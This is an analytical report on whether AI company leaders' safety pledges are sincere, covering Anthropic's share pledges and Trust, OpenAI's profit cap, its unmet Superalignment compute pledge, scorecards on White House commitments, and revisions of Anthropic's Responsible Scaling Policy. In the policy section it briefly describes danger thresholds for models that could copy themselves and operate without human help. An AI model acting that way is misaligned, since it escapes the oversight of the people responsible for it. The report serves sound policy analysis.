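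There is some reason to doubt that AI donors will give away their fortunes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier ones because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology.

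Amodei has already given away some of his shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found 4.6 million of them in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor recommends where to send it. Amodei still votes those shares but no longer owns them. They were worth about $380 million at the offering price and made up just under 2% of the 245 million shares listed under his name. A very rich person with no special mission might easily give that much.

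Two of Anthropic's early backers, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have gone further than the founders' pledge. A spokesperson for the couple told the New York Times that they had moved their entire Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The founders could do something similar once they can freely transfer their shares. Until then, the main thing they risk by pledging is embarrassment if they break the pledge.

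### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has placed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, in a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the Fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs because of AI. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

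This transfer is more than a promise, but it cost the founders much less than $70 billion. When the Fund gives shares away, all stockholders bear the cost in proportion to what they own, so the founders' part is about $7 billion. Anthropic also still controls the shares, because the Fund is a wholly owned subsidiary. The company says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different ways of giving. When EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) appeared, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money, and a month later it had still announced no timetable for payments.

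The timing also suggests a possible commercial explanation for the Fund. Anthropic announced it on 18 October, eight days before publishing its S-1, and Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the public was turning against AI. A company in that position could want a large charitable fund whatever its leaders believed.

Anthropic said the Fund, the founders' pledges and its employee donation programme together dedicate about 20% of its shares to the public good, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders' revocable pledges account for about 8 percentage points of that. About half of the staff take part in the employee programme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate and one for each that newer staff donate. Weinberg's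 *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* drew attention to what this costs investors. Matching donations could also help the company recruit people who want to give money away, so even a leader who cared only about growth might do it.

### Altman's missing shares and Brockman's stake

Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He did have a small indirect interest through a fund at the start-up investor Y Combinator that had invested in OpenAI before he worked there full time. OpenAI disclosed this on its website.

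In September 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI's board was discussing giving Sam Altman a stake in the company, possibly 7%. Altman told staff that there were no plans for a giant stake, while the board's chair confirmed that directors had discussed giving him equity. Altman received no equity in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. The company was valued at $500 billion that month, which would have made a 7% stake worth $35 billion, so he may have given up a fortune larger than that of any Anthropic founder.

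Sam Altman's explanation for not taking equity in OpenAI makes the decision look less like a sacrifice. He said on a podcast in 2024 that OpenAI's structure had required most of the nonprofit's directors to have no financial interest, and that he wished he had taken some equity so that people would stop asking about it. He was already rich from earlier investments. He also owns shares in companies that do business with OpenAI, including Reddit, which licenses its data to OpenAI.

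Altman's lack of a stake is evidence that he did not run OpenAI mainly for a direct share of its profits. But someone who wanted power or fame could have made the same choice, since running OpenAI brings plenty of both. The board could also grant him shares later. A company that sells stock to the public has to disclose what its directors and senior executives own, so OpenAI's prospectus will be the best place to check. Altman has also signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to donate most of their money. The pledge is no more binding than the Anthropic founders' promise.

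Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has made no comparable sacrifice. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. The stake makes motivated belief a risk, but it does not show that he is insincere, since most founders own shares in their companies. His private journal is more direct evidence of how he thought about money.

### OpenAI's profit cap

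When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and it expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

People who did not believe in the mission gave up the least by promising to cap profits. An investor or executive who thought AGI was a fantasy would expect the company never to earn enough for the cap to matter, whereas someone who expected AGI to produce enormous profits was giving up a great deal. A pretender would therefore have agreed to the cap in 2019 as readily as a believer, and the real test would come when those profits began to look possible.

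OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 and gave investors and staff ordinary shares. In a letter that May, Altman had said a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. OpenAI also said it needed a simpler structure to raise money. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have halved a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

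The OpenAI Foundation received its 26% of the shares in exchange for the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps of all investors and staff totaled $1 trillion and would be paid in full before the nonprofit received anything.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
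|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this simplified example, the Foundation does better with shares only if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover some of the loss in the most extreme cases. But the public lost most from the cap's removal in the case the cap was meant for, where AGI makes one company extraordinarily rich.

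A sincere leader could still have agreed to remove the cap. If OpenAI could not raise enough money under it, the company might have fallen behind and had no extraordinary profits to share. But a leader who cared only about investors would have wanted the cap removed even more, so its removal is mild evidence against sincerity. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI could have raised the money with the cap in place.

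The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, though the percentage falls as the company sells new shares. The Foundation's power over the company's board does not depend on keeping that percentage. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so if they halted a release, they would often be overruling their own decisions. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, without a deadline. Its first programme was worth $50 million, and it then planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year. One billion dollars is less than 1% of the stake's value at the restructuring, although a new foundation may need time to spend such sums well.

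### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic limited its leaders' control through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that benefit-corporation status alone would not make the company's directors answer to the public. Anthropic wanted directors to have both the incentives and the accountability to balance profit against its purpose when decisions would have effects far beyond the company.

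The Trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees choose their own successors. They include people from outside the industry, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in 2026.

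By October 2026 the Trust could fill four of seven board seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four was vacant and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties. The Trust had therefore elected only three of the six sitting directors, and Amodei was one of the other three. In the S-1, Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, so leaving a seat empty could weaken the Trust's control again. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check under what conditions stockholders could change or dissolve the Trust.

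Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders collective voting control on most corporate matters, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders' resulting 50.1% vote comes from a special share with no right to profits, and it lets them elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

Giving away money would not weaken this control. To keep a say over the special share, a founder needs to retain only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing. All seven could honour the 80% pledge and give away most of the remainder without losing their joint vote.

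Founders who feared that investors would push the company away from its mission would want this arrangement, but so would founders who wanted to keep their jobs. The 50.1% vote therefore provides almost no evidence about their beliefs. The Trust is better evidence, because the founders could have kept a conventional board and instead accepted the risk that the Trust's directors would overrule or even dismiss them. But the Trust also helped them present Anthropic as a responsible company to recruits and officials, and they will lose little by it unless its directors oppose them on something important.

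### Which acts separate believers best

The ranking below is based on how much the people who made each decision probably gave up, and how likely it is that someone only pretending to believe in the mission would have done the same. It is a judgement, since nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it.

| Act | Strength as evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Fairly strong | Leaders knew of a severe threat, and rivals accepted a deal |
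| 2. Banning customers with Chinese owners | Moderate | Lost revenue with little publicity, but also made copying harder |
| 3. Altman holding no direct stake | Moderate to weak | Counts against greed but not against a wish for power |
| 4. Creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Moderate to weak | Real loss of control on paper, with no costly clash so far in public |
| 5. Funding the Public Benefit Fund | Weak | Other stockholders bear most of the cost, and Anthropic keeps control |
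| 6. Pledging 80% of founders' shares | Weak until they pay | Founders can withdraw, and have given little so far |
| 7. Capping OpenAI's profits in 2019 | Very weak | Cost doubters almost nothing, and OpenAI removed it |

The order of the first two, the Pentagon refusal and the China ban, depends on which belief an observer wants to test. The refusal better shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept a large risk for a principle, but the ban relates more directly to the race argument they use to justify competing. An observer who doubts only that argument would rank the ban first.

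The Public Benefit Fund ranks above the founders' pledge because Anthropic has at least moved the shares, but the order could soon change. The founders will be able to transfer some of their shares from about May 2027 and all of them by that November. Directors and senior executives of listed US companies have to report gifts of their shares, so outsiders will be able to track at least some of the donations. If the founders gave most of their wealth to charities they do not control, it would be strong evidence that they care about more than money. It would not show that they believe humanity is safer because Anthropic builds frontier models, since people can give generously without ever having seriously questioned how they made their money.

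## Whether pledges are kept: OpenAI's promised computing power and the wider record

A pledge of computing power requires an AI company to give up more than most promises do, because chips running safety experiments cannot train or run a product at the same time. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in July 2023 and specified an amount. Several people who worked on the project have since described what they received.

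### The wording of July 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Existing methods relied on people to judge a model's behaviour, and would fail once models became much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve this problem. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" (computing power) to expand its work.

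OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the new team and promises 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort". In a later paragraph, it promises the same 20% "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. In the same paragraph, OpenAI calls the new team its main research bet but expects many other teams to contribute.

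Most people heard a simpler version of the pledge. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had ordered but not yet received.

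### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. Days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised share. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team of about 25 people published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not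 respond to Fortune's request for comment.

According to an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share of the company's compute at 1 to 2%. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

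Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and some may have resented how OpenAI treated them. Some of the New Yorker's four may also be among Fortune's six, so the reports can't be counted as ten independent accounts. But OpenAI has the allocation records and could correct the figure if it is wrong.

### What OpenAI later said it had promised

In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research, according to the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said the compute was always meant for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment. In this answer, OpenAI did not say how much compute it had used for safety so far. Altman repeated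 on 1 August that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading. OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team had no clear right to the full 20%. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, not for safety in general, and described the team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts count towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing.

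The broader reading also doesn't explain the refusals, because a company trying to use a fifth of its compute on this problem would have had little reason to turn down the team it had called its main bet.

The pledge's timing gives OpenAI a better defence. The four years do not end until July 2027, and the announcement did not say how much compute OpenAI would provide in any one year. Providing most of the compute near the end would even have suited the research plan, which needed vast amounts only after the team had built its automated researcher. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, and until then it refused to give the researchers compute that they wanted to use immediately.

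### How much 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year adding up to 20%. It could also have meant 1 or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

Growth makes these differences much larger. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and the company's total capacity grew from 100 units in the first year to 1,000 in the fourth. The table shows how many units OpenAI would owe under four readings of the pledge.

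| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of year 4 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all capacity each year | 20 | 43 | 93 | 200 | 356 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 5% a year on average, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.4% |

The most demanding reading of the pledge requires almost 18 times as much compute as the least demanding. Even if a company kept its pledge by giving alignment 20% of its 2023 chips every year, those chips would make up only 2% of its capacity by the fourth year.

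OpenAI has bought so much computing power since 2023 that its original stock is now a tiny part of its plans. Warren's *Letter to OpenAI* lists commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. According to The New Yorker, the promised 20% might be worth more than $1 billion. One billion dollars is about 0.2% of the combined value of those two contracts, so OpenAI could probably still meet the narrowest version of its pledge fairly easily before July 2027.

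The vague wording does not excuse the first year, though. The reported figure fits only one of the four readings, the one that leaves most of the compute until the end. At 5% a year, the team should have received 5 units. The reported 1 to 2% is only 1 to 2 units out of 100, or 2 to 4 if OpenAI's capacity had already doubled.

### Never meant, outbid, or meant by only some leaders

One explanation is that OpenAI's leaders never intended to provide the compute. The pledge helped the company immediately. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI would have to provide the compute only later, and outsiders couldn't see whether it did. A leader who was only pretending to care would have found such a promise attractive. The lack of any method for calculating the 20% and Murati's reported remark that it had never been realistic both fit this explanation.

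Alternatively, the leaders may have meant the pledge but later given the computing power to products instead. ChatGPT was growing quickly and needed chips, so the safety team's request might have seemed easiest to postpone at each quarterly budget. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a similar pressure across the industry, where rivals that do not spend money on safety can undercut a company that does. But if the leaders had found that they could not spare 20%, one might have expected them to announce a smaller figure. OpenAI instead told the senators that it was upholding the commitment.

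The defence that products needed the same chips is also weaker than it sounds, because a sincere belief has to affect what a leader does. If products get the chips whenever safety research needs them too, the leader's belief in safety has little effect in the cases that matter most.

Some leaders may also have meant the pledge while others did not. Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement, but other executives controlled the chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence at the company. Nobody left on the team had enough standing to win arguments about compute. On this account, the pledge is good evidence of what Sutskever and Leike believed, but not of what their colleagues believed.

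The sixth source disagreed about the timing, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. The timing matters a great deal for choosing between the explanations. Suppose an observer initially considers all three equally likely and uses the following illustrative probabilities.

| | Never meant | Meant but outbid | Meant by some leaders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repeated refusals and no method of counting | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
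| Chance that the serious trouble began after November 2023 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Result if it began after November | 28% | 17% | 55% |
| Result if it was there from the start | 67% | 18% | 14% |

If the shortage of computing power began after the boardroom fight in November 2023, the most likely explanation is a division among OpenAI's leaders. If it existed from the start, in July, they probably never meant to keep the pledge. Both accounts could be partly true, since a shortage could have existed from July and become worse in November. OpenAI's compute budgets for the last two quarters of 2023 would probably settle the question.

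The case is weaker evidence about Altman than about OpenAI. Kahn connects McGrew and Murati to the refusals but does not say that Altman made them. As chief executive, Altman could have overruled the refusals, though he may not have kept track of every request. His public statement in August 2024 is harder to explain, because Fortune had already reported the shortfall and he had good reason to check the numbers before repeating the 20% figure.

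### The White House commitments

One broken pledge could be an exception, so companies' wider record of keeping promises also matters. In the same month as the Superalignment announcement, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, reporting what the models could and could not do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

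Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies using only information that the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the original wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator where they found enough public evidence that it had kept its promise. Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole group discussed the rest.

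The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A detailed table in the same paper puts the average for weight security at 23% instead of 17%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data company that the table gives full marks by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models. Companies that made no audio or images also received full marks by default for marking AI-generated content, which gave Anthropic 4 of its 24 points.

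### Why OpenAI could come first

OpenAI got the highest score less than a year after closing the Superalignment team, to which it had promised the compute. The score did not cover that promise, which was not one of the White House commitments. The closest indicator was whether a company advanced AI safety research, and OpenAI earned that point by developing its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. If the researchers had withheld the point because of Superalignment, OpenAI would still have tied for first place, with 80%.

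Wang and colleagues would not have withheld the point under their own rules, however. They gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that worked against the commitment, and they excluded press reports. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI did lose the point on trust and safety teams, because the researchers found no evidence that it had given its team enough resources or authority.

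The scoring also treats cheap and expensive promises alike. If a company makes 25 promises that cost $1 million each and one that costs $1 billion, then breaks only the expensive one, it has kept 96% of its promises but delivered only 2.4% of the money. The second figure matters much more for judging belief, since leaders who were pretending would also keep cheap promises that improve the company's reputation. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, as one would expect, since the same information helps to sell the models.

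A yes-or-no score cannot show how well a company did something, either. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first commitments, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI all three points for testing its models, because they checked whether it tested for the promised risks, not how long the tests took.

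Assessors can disagree even about whether a company has done something. The companies had promised to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted by Transformer, said OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, reasoning that the programme had expanded to include such problems.

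### Reporting and conduct

A score based on disclosure is the share of its promises a company keeps, multiplied by the share of those kept promises for which it publishes evidence. Suppose two companies each keep 20 of 30 promises. If one publishes evidence for 90% of the promises it kept and the other for 50%, the first will score 60% and the second 33%, even though they kept the same number.

This problem is worst for security, because describing how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Some of the 11 zeros may therefore belong to companies that have good security but choose not to discuss it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator, so some disclosure is possible.

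A company that wants a better score may also find it easier to write a new policy page than to pay for better security. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members may have behaved better or only documented their safety work better.

Even perfect reporting would not show whether a promise changed what a company did, because the company might have tested its models or protected its weights anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of each commitment, which would be much better evidence that they took the commitment seriously.

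### Newer scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a year after the White House commitments, companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their models. This promise was easier to check than the earlier ones. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

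Many of the frameworks that companies did publish committed them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has broken its promise.

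The most recent comparable scoring is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from whistleblower protection to plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic received a C+. OpenAI received a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, and Google DeepMind also received a C. xAI, DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) failed.

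OpenAI's 83% and its C come from studies that measured different things, so the drop does not show that its conduct got worse. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had documented some action on each promise. The Future of Life Institute asked its experts how good the company's practices were and let them consider press reports and safety incidents as well as official documents. That makes it harder for a company to earn a good grade with paperwork alone. But the institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume their official reports were true.

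The grades also depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls. These objections apply more to the grades than to the reviewers' factual finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

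The institute also asked companies how fully they had implemented their own safety frameworks. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". OpenAI may have done less than the others, or it may have judged itself more strictly. Without an outside check, readers can't tell which, and a company could look worse than others only because it answered more candidly.

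### What makes a pledge checkable

Unlike most of the White House commitments, the Superalignment pledge had a number and a time limit, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. A checkable pledge also needs someone to measure the result and a consequence for failure.

| Feature | OpenAI's pledge in 2023 | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 20% of compute "secured to date", with no total | A stated number of hours on a named type of chip, for a defined kind of research |
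| Period | Four years, with no yearly amounts | A minimum for every quarter |
| Measurer | None named | An outside auditor who sees the records and publishes the total |
| Consequence | None stated | A payment to independent safety researchers for any shortfall |

A company that pledges a percentage of its computing power has to say what total the percentage refers to and what type of chip it will provide. If a safety team gets 20 of a company's 100 chips, but those 20 are older and run at a third of the speed of the rest, the team has only about 8% of the computing power. The pledge also has to define the work that counts, or the company can relabel existing work as safety work. Companies are reluctant to give even basic figures. When the Future of Life Institute asked for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team, OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without any numbers.

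If a pledge sets only a total due after four years, a company can do nothing for three of them and still say it is on schedule. Quarterly minimums would have revealed the Superalignment shortfall by the end of 2023, while the team still existed. They can be too rigid, because research needs change and a team of 25 people may be unable to use a large allocation at first. The company could therefore let the team return compute it does not need and publish the number of requests that managers refused. The returns and refusals would help show whether the team had enough compute.

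Someone who doesn't control the chips should also count them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices. An auditor could confirm how much compute a team had used without revealing the company's total capacity or what the experiments were about.

The only penalty OpenAI faced was embarrassment, which came after the team was gone. Suppose breaking a pledge saves a company $1 billion and an auditor has a 90% chance of catching it. A company that cares only about money will keep the pledge only if the penalty is more than about $1.1 billion. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own published safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation and note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Even a much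 larger fine would have little effect if the company could rewrite the promise before breaking it.

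## When a company rewrites its own promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The company had not broken the promise, because it had never reached the point where it had to stop. But people who had trusted Anthropic because of the promise now had reason to ask whether its leaders had ever meant it.

### Breaking, amending and letting lapse

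A company breaks a pledge if it violates the terms while they are in force. It amends a pledge openly if it publishes new terms before relying on them, and it lets a pledge lapse if it drops the pledge without saying so. It can also keep the wording but stretch the meaning, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment pledge.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has small examples of all three. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of model tests three days after its own deadline. It reported the breach itself that October and openly amended the policy to allow six months between rounds instead of three. Another promise lapsed in the same revision. Anthropic (2023) had originally promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". In the revised *Responsible Scaling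 Policy*, Anthropic (2024) promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses, and it did not include this change in its list of notable changes.

A concealed breach is strong evidence against sincerity, because the leaders are taking credit for something they have stopped doing. A three-day delay that the company itself reports is almost no evidence. An open amendment is harder to interpret, since leaders might publish one because they had learned something or because they expected the promise to become expensive. A lapse looks worse than an open amendment, though someone may simply have cut the passage to shorten a long document. The lapsed promise about finances mattered because keeping money in reserve for a pause would have cost Anthropic something every year, even if it never paused.

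The freedom to amend a promise also makes it a weaker signal from the start. Suppose a pause would cost $10 billion, and the company has an even chance of one day having to pause. A believer who means to keep the promise expects it to cost $5 billion. A pretender who plans to rewrite it in time risks only embarrassment, worth perhaps $1 billion, for an expected cost of $500 million. In Spence's model, a signal works because it costs less for the people who deserve to be believed, but an amendable promise costs them more.

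Four tests help to tell an honest correction from an escape.

- Could the company have foreseen its reason when it made the promise? If so, it either promised carelessly or did not expect to pay.
- Did the change come just as the promise began to bind? People can learn from experience at any time, but people avoiding a cost have to act before it falls due.
- Did the company disclose and explain the change?
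- Did the replacement cost the company anything? A believer who finds one safeguard unworkable will usually want another that does some of the same work.

### The wording of September 2023

Anthropic published version 1.0 of the policy on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

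Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet these rules' safety requirements. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months. If the model reached a warning threshold before the next level's safeguards were ready, training would stop until Anthropic either put the safeguards in place or showed that the test had been too cautious.

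In the policy, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. But in a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", it wrote that danger from other companies' models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

Anthropic had always kept the power to rewrite the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it did not emphasise this in public. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company described its rules as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps their most notable aspect.

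### Changes before 2026

| Version | Main changes | Effect on the pause commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Turned the self-replication threshold into a trigger for more testing, added a threshold for automating AI research, and let Anthropic lower safeguards if a rival lacked them | Kept the pause but made it easier to avoid |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two and dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Let Anthropic leave ASL-4 undefined for longer |
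| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop | Made ASL-3 easier to satisfy |

Version 2.0 put its rule about rivals in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to admit how high that risk was and press the US government to act. The rule came close to the excuse Anthropic had rejected in its 2023 footnote. Yet the opening summary still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, as did the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite. A reader who skipped the footnotes would have thought the promise much firmer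 than it was.

Anthropic eased the standard in version 2.2, released on 14 May 2025. It reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users who got round its protections. The reasoning may have been sound, but the change came eight days before the company first had to meet the standard, when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. As news of the safeguards broke, a critic published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. "Quietly" was fair for this change, which Anthropic logged as a minor revision to a footnote.

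### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 protections, but harder measures, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, became recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It replaced the old commitment with four new or expanded measures.

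| Measure | What Anthropic undertook | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | To publish an overall assessment of its models' risks every three to six months and explain why the benefits justify them | Anthropic writes the reports and chooses what to redact |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | To publish safety goals and grade its own progress | The goals are not binding |
| External review | To show independent experts a nearly complete Risk Report and ask them to comment publicly | Compulsory only if a model is "highly capable" and the public report has significant redactions |
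| Commitments about competitors | To delay models if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival can show strong safety measures | Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before either applies |

"Highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the appendix on competitors, Anthropic also promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost was similar, though not necessarily to delay anything. These commitments are conditional, like the calls later in 2026 for a coordinated slowdown, and a single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match its safer competitors.

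The rewrite did add one check. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Previously, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could decide that safeguards were sufficient and then inform the board and the Trust.

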